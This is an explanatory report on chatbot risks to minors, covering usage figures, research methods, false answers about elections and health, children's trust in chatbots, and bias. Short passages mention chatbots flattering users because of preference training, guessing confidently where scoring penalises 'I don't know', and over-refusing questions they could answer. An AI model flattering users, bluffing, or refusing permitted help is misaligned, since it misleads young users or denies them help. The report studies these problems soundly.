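# Psychological, social and informational risks of AI chatbots, especially for children and adolescents

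## How chatbots work, who uses them, and how risk is measured

An AI chatbot is a program that holds open-ended conversations by generating text or speech with a large language model, a statistical model built from a very large body of writing. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released to the public in November 2022. Most teenagers in Britain and the United States now use a chatbot, mainly for schoolwork and looking things up, and a minority also use one for company or to talk about their feelings. Doctors, regulators and parents have raised concerns about false and biased answers, flattery, manipulation, emotional dependence, sexual conversation with minors, and replies to delusional or suicidal users.

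### From text prediction to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. The program picks one, usually at random but weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds. To build the model, engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and tune them until its predictions match real text from web pages, books and other sources. This procedure favours likely wording, so accuracy depends on how common true sentences are in the training text and on whether the product runs a web search and adds the results to the text that the model continues.

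At this stage the model may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in writing. Developers therefore train it further on sample dialogues and then use preference training, in which people compare alternative answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those rated higher. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) note in their research review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, that preference training can make a chatbot more likely to flatter its users.

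Before the user's first message, the operator (the company running the product) gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that users do not normally see. These instructions can rule out topics, set a tone and define a persona with a name, temperament and life story that the replies should stick to. With different system prompts, the same model can serve as a homework tutor or a fictional boyfriend. On some companion services, users write the personas themselves.

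The model retains nothing from one message to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the app resends the conversation, up to a maximum length, and the model continues it. For memory across chats, the app saves notes or old messages and inserts the relevant ones into the conversation. When a chatbot mentions a teenager's exam from last week, the app has inserted a line about it. Everything in the conversation affects the probabilities of what follows, so the tone of a long exchange can drift far from where it started.

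Most large services also run safety filters, separate programs that score the user's message, the draft reply or both, and that can block a reply, replace it or add a helpline number. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, cites a 2025 test in which even the best moderation system missed roughly one in three risky exchanges between young people and AI. Operators can change the model, the system prompt or the filter at any time, so a test result applies only to one product on one date, and sometimes only to one type of account.

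### The products that minors meet

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are marketed as assistants for any task. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, play a friend, partner or fictional character. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. It used the same two categories, based on how companies market each product, but found that children do not use chatbots only as marketed. Half of those who had used a general-purpose chatbot had used it for something personal, such as advice about their health or a chat about their interests.

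Users of general-purpose chatbots were still more likely to have sought personal advice from one (46%, against 28% of companion users). Companion users were more likely to have used theirs socially, for role-play, flirting or hanging out (43% against 28%). The companion figures are rough because they come from only 77 children.

Other chatbots reach minors inside a product they already have. Snapchat contains My AI, and Meta has built Meta AI into its social apps, so a parent who checks a phone for a chatbot app may find none. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker) lists school-issued devices among the routes of access. A chatbot on a school laptop implies the school's approval, but *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) points out that a school may approve vocabulary practice while the same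 account permits role-play at home. Some toys now connect a microphone and speaker to a language model over the internet, which lets children use a chatbot before they can read. The main surveys start at age 8, 10 or 13, so they provide little data on children who cannot yet read.

### How many minors use chatbots

The newest British figures come from Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 81% of those aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, against 64% of adults, and 35% of the children who used chatbots did so daily. Of users aged 8 to 17, 9% had used one for company or someone to talk to, while 53% had used one for schoolwork. (Children of the Digital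 Age gives the base of the 81% as internet users aged 8 to 17, so some doubt hangs over the younger children.)

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, carried out in September and October 2025. About 64% used chatbots, and about three in ten did so every day. ChatGPT was by far the most widely used, at 59%. Character.AI, the only companion chatbot of the six that Pew named, was used by 9% of teenagers overall and 14% of those in households earning under $75,000 a year, double the share in richer households.

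The pattern is similar in Australia, where 78% of 10- to 17-year-olds have used a general-purpose chatbot and 8% have used an AI companion. Companion use was more common among children with a diagnosed mental health condition (17%). Of parents whose child had used a general-purpose chatbot, 85% knew about it, compared with only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion.

All these figures are self-reported. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026) instead analysed device data from 6,488 young people aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed a monitoring app from Aura, a company whose chief medical officer is one of the authors. Between September 2024 and April 2025, 50.4% of those aged 15 to 17 used a generative AI app, as did 42.0% of those aged 13 to 14, 20.5% of those aged 10 to 12 and 9.4% of those aged 8 to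 9. The last two groups are under 13, the minimum age most online services set because of US privacy rules.

The median user spent 0.18 minutes a day on chatbots, about 11 seconds, but a few heavy users raised the mean to 2.37 minutes. The heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day. These times are probably underestimates, because the measure relies largely on active typing and would miss much of the reading. Families that buy monitoring software may also differ from others, and the app cannot record use on devices where it isn't installed, such as a school laptop. These gaps, together with the earlier dates of the data, may explain why adoption is lower than Pew's figure.

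How a survey defines AI use can change the totals even more. Nominet's *Almost all young Brits use AI* (2026) reports that 97% of British 8- to 17-year-olds use "AI tools", which in that survey included voice assistants. In Nominet's *AI and young people’s Everyday lives*, the share using stand-alone AI services such as ChatGPT at least weekly is 30%.

Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly one in five adolescents use publicly available AI tools for emotional support or mental health guidance. *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2025) cites an earlier American study, which found that one in eight adolescents and young adults sought mental health advice from such tools. The two figures do not establish a trend, because the age groups differ and emotional support is a broader category than advice, though the gap may reflect growth in use.

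### Why estimates of companionship run from 9% to 72%

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, reported in 2025 that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions. Most of the gap between this much-quoted figure and Ofcom's 9% comes from the wording of the surveys, not from a difference between the two countries.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 72% includes teenagers who had used any chatbot, including ChatGPT, for role-play, casual chat, talking about emotions or practising a social situation. A teenager who once rehearsed an awkward conversation with ChatGPT would therefore be counted. Ofcom's 9% covers children who gave company or having someone to talk to as one of their reasons for using a chatbot, so it depends on whether children see their conversations that way.

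The surveys also use different denominators. Common Sense Media's percentage is of all teenagers and Ofcom's is of chatbot users only, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. If about 81% of British children use chatbots, Ofcom's 9% of users is roughly 7% of all children. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of all US teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, or about 19% of the 64% who use one.

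Reports are often unclear about which group a percentage describes. An earlier Ofcom study found that 11% had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". DIGIT described them as 11% of all 8- to 17-year-olds, but Our Safer Schools (2026) described them as 11% of those who use AI. Since 56% of the age group used AI at all, 11% of users would be about 6% of all children that age.

| Source | Who is in the denominator | What counted | Share |
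|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, as restated by Maheux and colleagues | US teenagers, users or not | Any companion-like use of any chatbot | 72% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australian users aged 10–17 | At least one personal use | 54% |
| Aura, as reported by Chatterjee | US adolescents who use chatbots | Use for companionship | 42% |
| Vodafone poll | UK users aged 11–16 | Would describe a chatbot as like a friend | 31% |
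| Herbert and colleagues | Australian users aged 10–17 | A personal or social reason for use | 29% |
| McClain and colleagues | All US teenagers aged 13–17 | Casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | All US teenagers aged 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Ofcom | UK users aged 8–17 | Company or someone to talk to | 9% |

The two Australian rows are the most instructive because the same children answered both questions. When asked what they had done with a chatbot, 54% named something personal, while 29% gave a personal or social reason when asked why. The Vodafone figure, from The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026), reflects an opinion about the chatbot, so it could include a child who uses it only for maths. None of the figures measures emotional dependence. Those near the bottom of the table are the better guide to how many minors deliberately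 seek company from a chatbot, while the higher ones indicate how many have had a personal conversation with one, perhaps once.

### What is different about children and adolescents

Adolescents respond strongly to rewards and to the approval of others. A review by Nagata and colleagues describes adolescence as a period of heightened sensitivity to peers, strong emotional reactions and a still-forming identity. This general picture is well established in developmental psychology, although individuals vary a great deal. It is much less certain whether praise from a chatbot affects a teenager as praise from a friend does. There is some direct evidence that software can influence adolescents socially, at least briefly. In research on virtual characters cited in the review, adolescents took more risks after meeting an avatar that encouraged risk-taking, and fewer after meeting one that discouraged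 it.

The brain networks that restrain impulses are still developing through the teenage years. This finding is also solid, but its relevance to chatbots is mostly inferred. In one cross-sectional study in the same review, adolescents who had more difficulty with inhibition, emotional control and planning were more likely to use generative AI and found it more useful for schoolwork. This could be because weak self-control leads to heavy use, but it fits equally well with pupils needing more help if they struggle to plan an essay.

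Of these features, trust in a confident speaker is the least settled for chatbots. Young children readily attribute life and feeling to objects. Radesky and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 46% of 6- to 10-year-olds believed that a voice assistant can think, 65% that it can be a friend and 41% that they could trust it with a secret. Those assistants were an older kind of device and spoke far less fluently than today's chatbots. Other researchers found that some middle school pupils believed ChatGPT is always correct. According to DIGIT, 40% of AI users aged 13 to 17 would trust a news article written by AI at least as much as one written by a person. These results show misplaced trust, but they do not show that a confident tone causes it, and adults also trust chatbots too much.

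*Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* says that cognitive control, critical literacy and help-seeking are still developing in adolescence, which "potentially" raises susceptibility to harm. The qualifier is fair, because showing that minors are more susceptible than adults would require comparing how both groups are affected by the same kind of conversation. Nagata and colleagues report that research on generative AI and mental health has so far dealt largely with adults.

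### Output, exposure and harm

A bad chatbot output, a minor's exposure to it, and any resulting harm are distinct, though public discussion often treats them as one. A bad output is a reply that a chatbot should not have produced, such as dangerous dieting advice. Exposure occurs when a minor receives such a reply. Harm is a change for the worse in the minor's health, behaviour or relationships that would not have happened without the exposure.

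How often a chatbot fails tests, how often it gives bad replies in actual use, and how often those replies cause harm can differ widely. A chatbot may fail a test badly on a question that hardly any child asks. A rare failure can still occur many times if the chatbot is widely used. If one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, 1,000 of every ten million conversations will contain it. A teenager may laugh at a bad reply or ignore it. Harm can also arise when every reply is innocuous but the conversations run until three in the morning. Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends and comes to rely on it instead of talking to them.

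The Australian survey measured exposure to potential harm. Of the children who had used a chatbot, 20% reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction, and 6% said a chatbot had given them harmful advice. The children judged what counted, and Herbert and colleagues did not set out to trace the effects of these interactions. When asked about feelings, 47% of users said a chatbot had at some time made them feel something negative, such as worried or angry, and 85% said one had made them feel something positive. Negative feelings can be brief, so these answers are only limited evidence of harm.

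### What each kind of evidence can show

In a simulated-user test, researchers or another model play the user, so no real person is at risk. These tests can show that a product produces a given bad output and, with enough repetitions, how often it does so under the test conditions. A single-turn test scores one reply, while a multi-turn test scores a whole conversation, which matters because some of the risks that Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) covers depend on how an exchange develops over time. Simulated-user tests can't show how many minors write messages like the simulated user's, and an adult tester or a model may not write as a distressed 14-year-old would. Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. Saha and colleagues found that they often measure technical performance rather than protection from harm.

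Surveys can estimate how many minors use chatbots, what they use them for, and what they remember encountering there. The estimates depend a good deal on who is sampled. Pew recruits its panel mainly by randomly sampling home addresses, whereas eSafety used an online panel of volunteers and set quotas to match the population. Researchers for both surveys reached the children through a parent, and Herbert and colleagues warn that some children may have hidden their use of AI companions.

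Device records avoid the errors caused by faulty memory and embarrassment, but they lack context. In their keystroke study, Maheux and colleagues could read what 3,363 young people typed but not what the chatbots replied, so they could only infer what users were exposed to. They counted one user's typing in one app on one day as a single unit. Of these units, 62% involved use as a tool and 6% involved friend-like conversation. Heavy users contribute more units than light users, so these percentages are not shares of children.

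Correlational studies examine whether chatbot use is associated with well-being, and most measure each person only once. A review by Nagata and colleagues describes one in which Chinese university students who used chatbots reported more depression than those who did not. Chatbots may have lowered their mood, low mood may have led them to use chatbots, or loneliness may have led to both. Longitudinal studies measure the same people repeatedly, so they can show which change came first. The review discusses only one such study of adolescents, also from China, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This is evidence against a simple explanation in which chatbots make teenagers ill, but it is only one study, and an average across a sample can hide serious harm to a few people.

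Randomised experiments assign people by chance to different chatbots, or to none, so that the chatbot is the only possible systematic cause of later differences between the groups. They provide the best evidence of causation, but most last from minutes to weeks and recruit adults. No ethics committee would let researchers assign distressed teenagers to a chatbot they expected to be harmful, so experiments with minors can only study mild and reversible effects.

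In a case report, a clinician describes one or a few patients. The report can show that an outcome is possible and suggest how it came about, and for rare events it may be the only evidence available. But it has no comparison group, and so many people use chatbots that some will fall ill during heavy use by coincidence. Nagata and colleagues advise caution about highly publicised cases because longitudinal and population data are lacking.

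Court filings need even more care. A complaint presents one side's case, with excerpts chosen by its lawyers, and its claims are allegations unless a court or the company confirms them. Yet filings sometimes quote long chat logs that researchers could not otherwise obtain. A complete, authentic log can show what the chatbot wrote and that the minor received it, but it does not by itself show whether the minor would have come to harm anyway. If the parties settle out of court, nobody rules on that question.

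## False and misleading answers

Minors use chatbots mainly for schoolwork and looking things up, so more of them are exposed to false answers than to any other risk. An answer can mislead in several ways, and the remedy depends on the cause.

### How an answer goes wrong

A hallucination is a false statement that a model fluently presents as fact. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* gives an example from Llama 2, an old Meta model, which produced the statement that Californians can vote by text message. No American state allows this. A model can produce such a sentence even if nobody has written it before, because it assembles likely words.

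A chatbot may also repeat a falsehood published elsewhere, especially if it searches the web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes Meta AI's reply to a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The reply attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never run the story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating the magazine. The error came from the choice of sources, so a model with a better memory could have made it too.

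Chatbots sometimes give answers that were once true but are now outdated. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found that a fifth of the English answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to voters' questions relied on past election cycles. An old registration deadline can keep someone from voting, and an old crisis-line number could do much more serious harm.

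Omissions are harder to spot, because every statement in the answer may be true and someone new to a subject seldom knows what is missing. In the same study, an answer counted as incomplete if its main point was correct but a voter who followed it could still have a ballot rejected, for example because it left out a required step.

Disinformation is false information that a person spreads on purpose. Someone may plant it on websites where chatbots will find it, or ask a chatbot to write it, as a pupil might who wants a fake news story about a teacher. The intent is the person's. The *Le Point* video was disinformation when its makers released it, and Meta AI then passed the claim on without any such purpose. (A chatbot can also argue for a position using only true statements, which is a matter of persuasion.)

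### Why models guess

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known poet. In the training text, the words "was born on" nearly always precede a date, so the model gives most of the probability to dates. If the poet's birthday appeared often in that text, the correct date is much more likely than the others. If not, many dates are about equally likely, and the program still picks one and gives it in a sentence that reads as smoothly as a true one.

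Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but common ways of scoring answers discourage it. Developers train and compare models on questions with known answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. On 100 questions where a guess has a 20% chance of being right, a model that always guesses scores about 20 points and gives about 80 false answers, while a model that always answers "I don't know" scores 0.

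If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is one half for a 1-point penalty and three quarters for a 3-point penalty.

A heavy penalty may also lead the model to decline questions it could have answered well. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* that a refusal can be one more barrier for a young person already reluctant to seek help. "I don't know" is nearly always a good reply to a trivia question beyond the model's knowledge, but a good reply about a worrying symptom would also say who could help.

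### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises guessing. Its 6,000 questions came from academic and industry sources and covered 42 topics in six domains, including health and law. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a wrong answer lowers a model's score by as much as a correct answer raises it, and declining to answer does not lower the score.

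The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In its tests in October and November 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with the last two running at maximum effort.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a rate of 50% (10 out of 20), though it gave a false answer to only 10% of the questions. A model that gets 20 right and 8 wrong and declines the other 72 has a rate of just 10%, but it would be of little use for homework because it leaves most questions unanswered.

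Claude Fable 5.2, the top model on the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly. Those 12% are more than half of the 21% it failed to get right, so its hallucination rate must be above one half. A user of such a model would get correct answers most of the time, but would still usually get a definite answer when the model could not answer correctly.

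The questions in Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test whether a model can recall specialist knowledge, and they are far harder than a question about photosynthesis. Models have also improved quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

### Answers about elections and the news

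Voting rules suit accuracy tests because they have official answers. Few minors vote, but many of their questions, such as those about exam rules or age limits, also have answers that vary by place and change from year to year.

In October 2026 Dewey Square Group, an American public affairs firm, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report on the study, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

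How often answers were wrong or outdated depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of the work through an interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with those from the website and found them similar.

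In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues, working for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten states. Analysts compared the answers with complete ones they had compiled from official sources. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate.

In total, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, close to the 13.9% in the later test. These rates may be higher than a typical voter would get, at least in the earlier study, because the team chose states with recent rule changes or disputes. The team also asked each question only once, so small differences between models mean little.

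Every model did worse in Spanish than in English, and the gap was large. Only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete. A child who uses a chatbot in the language spoken at home may therefore get poorer answers than classmates do. The models had more trouble with local details than with well-known false claims. When the researchers asked leading questions based on rumours about voting machines or non-citizen voters, no model affirmed the false claim more than 4% of the time.

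An incomplete answer does less damage if it sends the user to a reliable source. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative election information less than half the time.

Questions about current events are also difficult for chatbots because the facts may be newer than the model's training data. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study's higher figure, a 90% failure rate, also includes bias and poor choice of sources. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* adds that 26% of answers to questions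 of lasting interest contained errors, compared with 44% of answers about breaking news.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the best-known study of AI assistants' answers about news in October 2025. According to Voronoi, a data graphics site, the assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases evaluated, across languages and regions. That figure includes serious sourcing problems as well as factual mistakes, so the assistants made false statements less often than it suggests. The study also predates the current models by about a year.

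### Answers about health

Lamplighter (2026), a local American newspaper, reports results from Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of AI use by tweens and teens. Of the young people who used AI, 57% had sought information or advice about their health or body. For such questions, 12% said they would consult a chatbot before a parent, teacher or other trusted adult, as did 27% of daily users.

There is much less evidence on the quality of those answers than on the quality of answers about elections. OpenAI's HealthBench, which Artificial Analysis also runs, grades replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. The conversations cover topics from emergency referrals to global health, so a good overall score would not show how well a chatbot answers a 14-year-old's question about dieting or contraception.

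Surveys that ask children about harmful advice cannot fill the gap, because a child who believes a false answer has no reason to report it. A good health answer also needs more than accuracy. Cha and colleagues showed chatbot replies to 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with young people in difficulty. They identified some replies that looked appropriate but could have made the young person's situation worse.

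### Whom children choose to ask

A false answer can do little damage if the child doesn't believe it. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden studied an earlier step, whom a child chooses to ask. They preregistered the study, recording their plans in advance, and published it in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail.

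The researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. For each of 21 questions, the child chose to ask either a parent in a nearby room, by smartphone, or ChatGPT's voice mode, on a tablet. Only the one they chose answered. Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as what their first word was. Seven were about making sense of people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing.

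Scores for each type of question ranged from −7 (always chose the parent) to +7 (always chose ChatGPT). On factual questions, the six-year-olds averaged 2.23 and the eight-year-olds 2.09, which means they chose ChatGPT on about four and a half of the seven questions. On questions about other people, the averages were 2.74 and 2.83, or nearly five of the seven. On questions about their own lives, the children preferred the parent, averaging −2.60 at age six and −4.26 at age eight.

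Most of this is sensible, since ChatGPT can probably answer more questions about the moon than most parents can but has no information about a child's first word. The questions about other people are more troubling, because the reason a classmate keeps staring depends on who the classmate is and what happened at break, and a parent is far more likely to know that.

Several features of the experiment may have favoured ChatGPT. The children had chatted with it for about five minutes beforehand, it had their names and interests, and it may have been a novelty. All the children came from one Swedish university city. The researchers did not ask them for reasons, so the results don't distinguish children who trusted the tablet more from those who picked it because it was more fun. The study shows which source the children preferred, but not how often children believe a false answer from that source.

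When asked who knows the most, 51% of the children said the AI, 23% said their parents and 26% said both equally. Yet 82% said the AI could make mistakes. Among the eight-year-olds, 94% said this, and only one thought a parent knew more. The older children were more aware that ChatGPT can be wrong but were also more impressed by it.

Trust in machines as sources may grow with age. In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that both children and adults trusted voice assistants more than they trusted people. Six-year-olds trusted the assistants more than four- and five-year-olds did, and adults trusted them more than children did, which suggests that people do not simply grow out of overtrust. Participants were also more inclined to ask the assistants about nature than about social matters, but the Uppsala team found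 no such difference with ChatGPT. People may consider today's chatbots better qualified to discuss social matters, though the two studies differ in too many ways to settle that.

### Whether children notice errors, and what might help

Young children can judge a source by its record of accuracy if they get to see it. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment in which children first watched a robot and a person name familiar objects, so they could tell who was naming them correctly. The children then chose which one to ask about unfamiliar objects. A child who asks a chatbot about something new usually has no such record to judge it by.

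Even adults struggle to catch errors outside their own subjects. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a study of university students, concludes that they notice obvious errors in familiar fields but miss subtle ones in complex or unfamiliar material. It cites research in which medical trainees detected AI hallucinations with only 55% accuracy. Schoolchildren are unlikely to do better, because they know less about most of the things they ask about.

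Clear, fluent statements tend to feel truer, and the students described hallucinations as "convincing" and "specific". Cha and colleagues cite research showing that children are more likely to rely on surface cues such as confidence when they judge information. A chatbot can be just as fluent when it is guessing, so these cues are less reliable than they are with people, many of whom hesitate when they are unsure.

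A false answer can also affect children who did not ask for it. In classroom studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, children fell quiet when classmates used AI answers to dismiss what they had said. A false answer used this way could silence a child who is right.

Some researchers have tried to teach children about hallucination by exposing them to it. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students wrote the configuration for a chatbot and then tested it. A separate model graded each configuration for clarity, specificity and coherence. If a configuration did poorly on any of these, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong, with no sign of the change on the screen.

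The exercise is based on the plausible idea that students have to see mistakes to learn about them. But the planted errors stopped once the configuration was good enough, so students could conclude that careful instructions prevent hallucination, when a well-instructed chatbot can still invent a date.

Researchers have little evidence yet on whether lessons or warnings protect children. For most of the risks that Saha and colleagues catalogued, researchers had proposed countermeasures but built few of them and evaluated even fewer. A label saying that AI can make mistakes may not add much, since nearly all the eight-year-olds in Uppsala already accepted that.

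Asking the chatbot to go back over the evidence and sources and summarise them might help more. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, recommends this habit and says the second answer is usually better. His advice comes from long experience with tools for adults, and researchers would still need to test whether children adopt the habit and benefit from it.

### Compared with what?

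Search engines, friends and social media also misinform children, so a chatbot's error rate means little unless it is compared with theirs. Scientific American notes that YouTube consistently shows children AI-generated videos with questionable claims, often presented as educational. A child who gave up chatbots for such videos might well be worse informed.

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, compared chatbots with search engines. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put these questions to the six most commonly used chatbots in the United States and to four search engines.

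The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot answer as a failure only if it did nothing to challenge the falsehood, and a search as a failure only if all the relevant links on the first page of results repeated it. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often. The standard was generous to search engines, since a page passed if it contained one sound link, whether or not a user would have clicked on it.

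The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those on Microsoft's Bing failed to debunk most of them. These summaries matter for minors because a child can read one without choosing to use AI.

An AI summary can be wrong even when it links to sources. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the sources cited. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* cites another study that found error rates of 37% to 56%. If the second study counted whole answers rather than single claims, the results are closer than they look. When one claim in nine is unsupported and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

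The chatbots' good result in NPR's test may not extend to every subject. Google objected that the test questions were rare and unlike normal use. NewsGuard had also already investigated the stories in the test. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where reliable sources are sparse. Nobody publishes fact checks of a rumour at one school, and a new diet craze may spread for weeks before anyone examines it.

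The 2026 test also does not establish that chatbots have improved, because it used a different set of chatbots from NewsGuard's earlier tests and its own scoring. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that in August 2025 ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of NewsGuard's news tests, up from 18% a year earlier.

NPR did not compare chatbots with friends, parents or social media feeds. To do that, researchers would have to ask each source the same questions and check the replies. Parents would probably do worse than ChatGPT when asked the distance to the moon and much better when asked their child's first word. A question about a classmate who keeps staring may have no correct answer, and a parent who says "it depends" could be giving the most useful reply.

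## Bias and stereotypes

A chatbot is biased when it systematically portrays or treats groups of people differently, which it can do without saying anything false. YouthREX's *AI and Possible Representational Harm for Diverse Students* (2026) describes AI-written texts in which Indigenous people appear as a topic for students to learn about but rarely as students themselves. A single text like this would look harmless because the pattern is visible only across many texts.

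### Kinds of bias, and what is not bias

A chatbot can stereotype the people it writes about, for example by portraying teenagers as always in trouble. It can also treat its users unequally, for example by giving one of two pupils who ask the same question a worse answer because of that pupil's apparent ethnicity. Political slant is a consistent tilt towards one party or ideology, including in what the chatbot leaves out. Quality can also differ between languages and dialects. In the election test, every model did worse in Spanish than in English.

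A chatbot's wording is partly random, and random errors affect all groups alike. A poor reply to one girl is therefore not evidence of bias if boys get poor replies just as often.

Some differences in how chatbots answer different users are deliberate and reasonable. A chatbot should use simpler words with a nine-year-old and give a helpline number for the right country. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited 41 models by presenting the same mental health cases as coming from a clinician, a relative or the patient. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave the others simpler, more hedged advice. Simpler wording is easy to defend, but it would be harder to justify leaving out a treatment the patient might have wanted to ask about.

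### Where bias comes from

Training text over-represents some people and some ways of writing. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research finding that African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, made up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity removed it disproportionately.

Preference training can add to the problem. Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores the chatbot's draft answers. Other research cited by Haq and Saldías found that reward models often scored text in African American English lower than standard English. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to avoid the dialect, even if no rater intended that.

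Instructions are a third source. A tutoring service might put a pupil's ethnicity or disability into the system prompt so that the model can personalise its feedback, and the model may then fall back on what its training text associates with that label. Even without a label, a name, a spelling habit or a saved note can suggest who the user is. Training that rewards replies for seeming well matched to the user could then favour stereotyped ones. (Matching the user's opinions is a separate problem, sycophancy.)

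### The matched-pair test

Researchers test for unequal treatment by sending a chatbot pairs of messages that differ in only one feature, such as a name, a dialect or a stated identity. Graders then judge the replies without knowing which message each one answers.

Suppose researchers send a chatbot 500 pairs of messages, with one message in each pair from group A and the other from group B. The two replies are equally good or equally bad in 440 pairs, the reply to A is worse in 40, and the reply to B is worse in 20. The 440 pairs show that differences are uncommon, but only the other 60 can show which group the chatbot favours.

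If the chatbot were erratic but not biased between these groups, each of the 60 pairs would be as likely to go against A as against B, and the expected split would be 30 to 30. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20, in either direction, would then occur only about once in 70 tests. The chatbot therefore probably treats A worse, though the gap is modest. A got the worse reply in 8% of all pairs and B in 4%.

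A model can give different replies to the same message. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) therefore compares the differences between patient groups with the variation in each model's replies when the same message is repeated.

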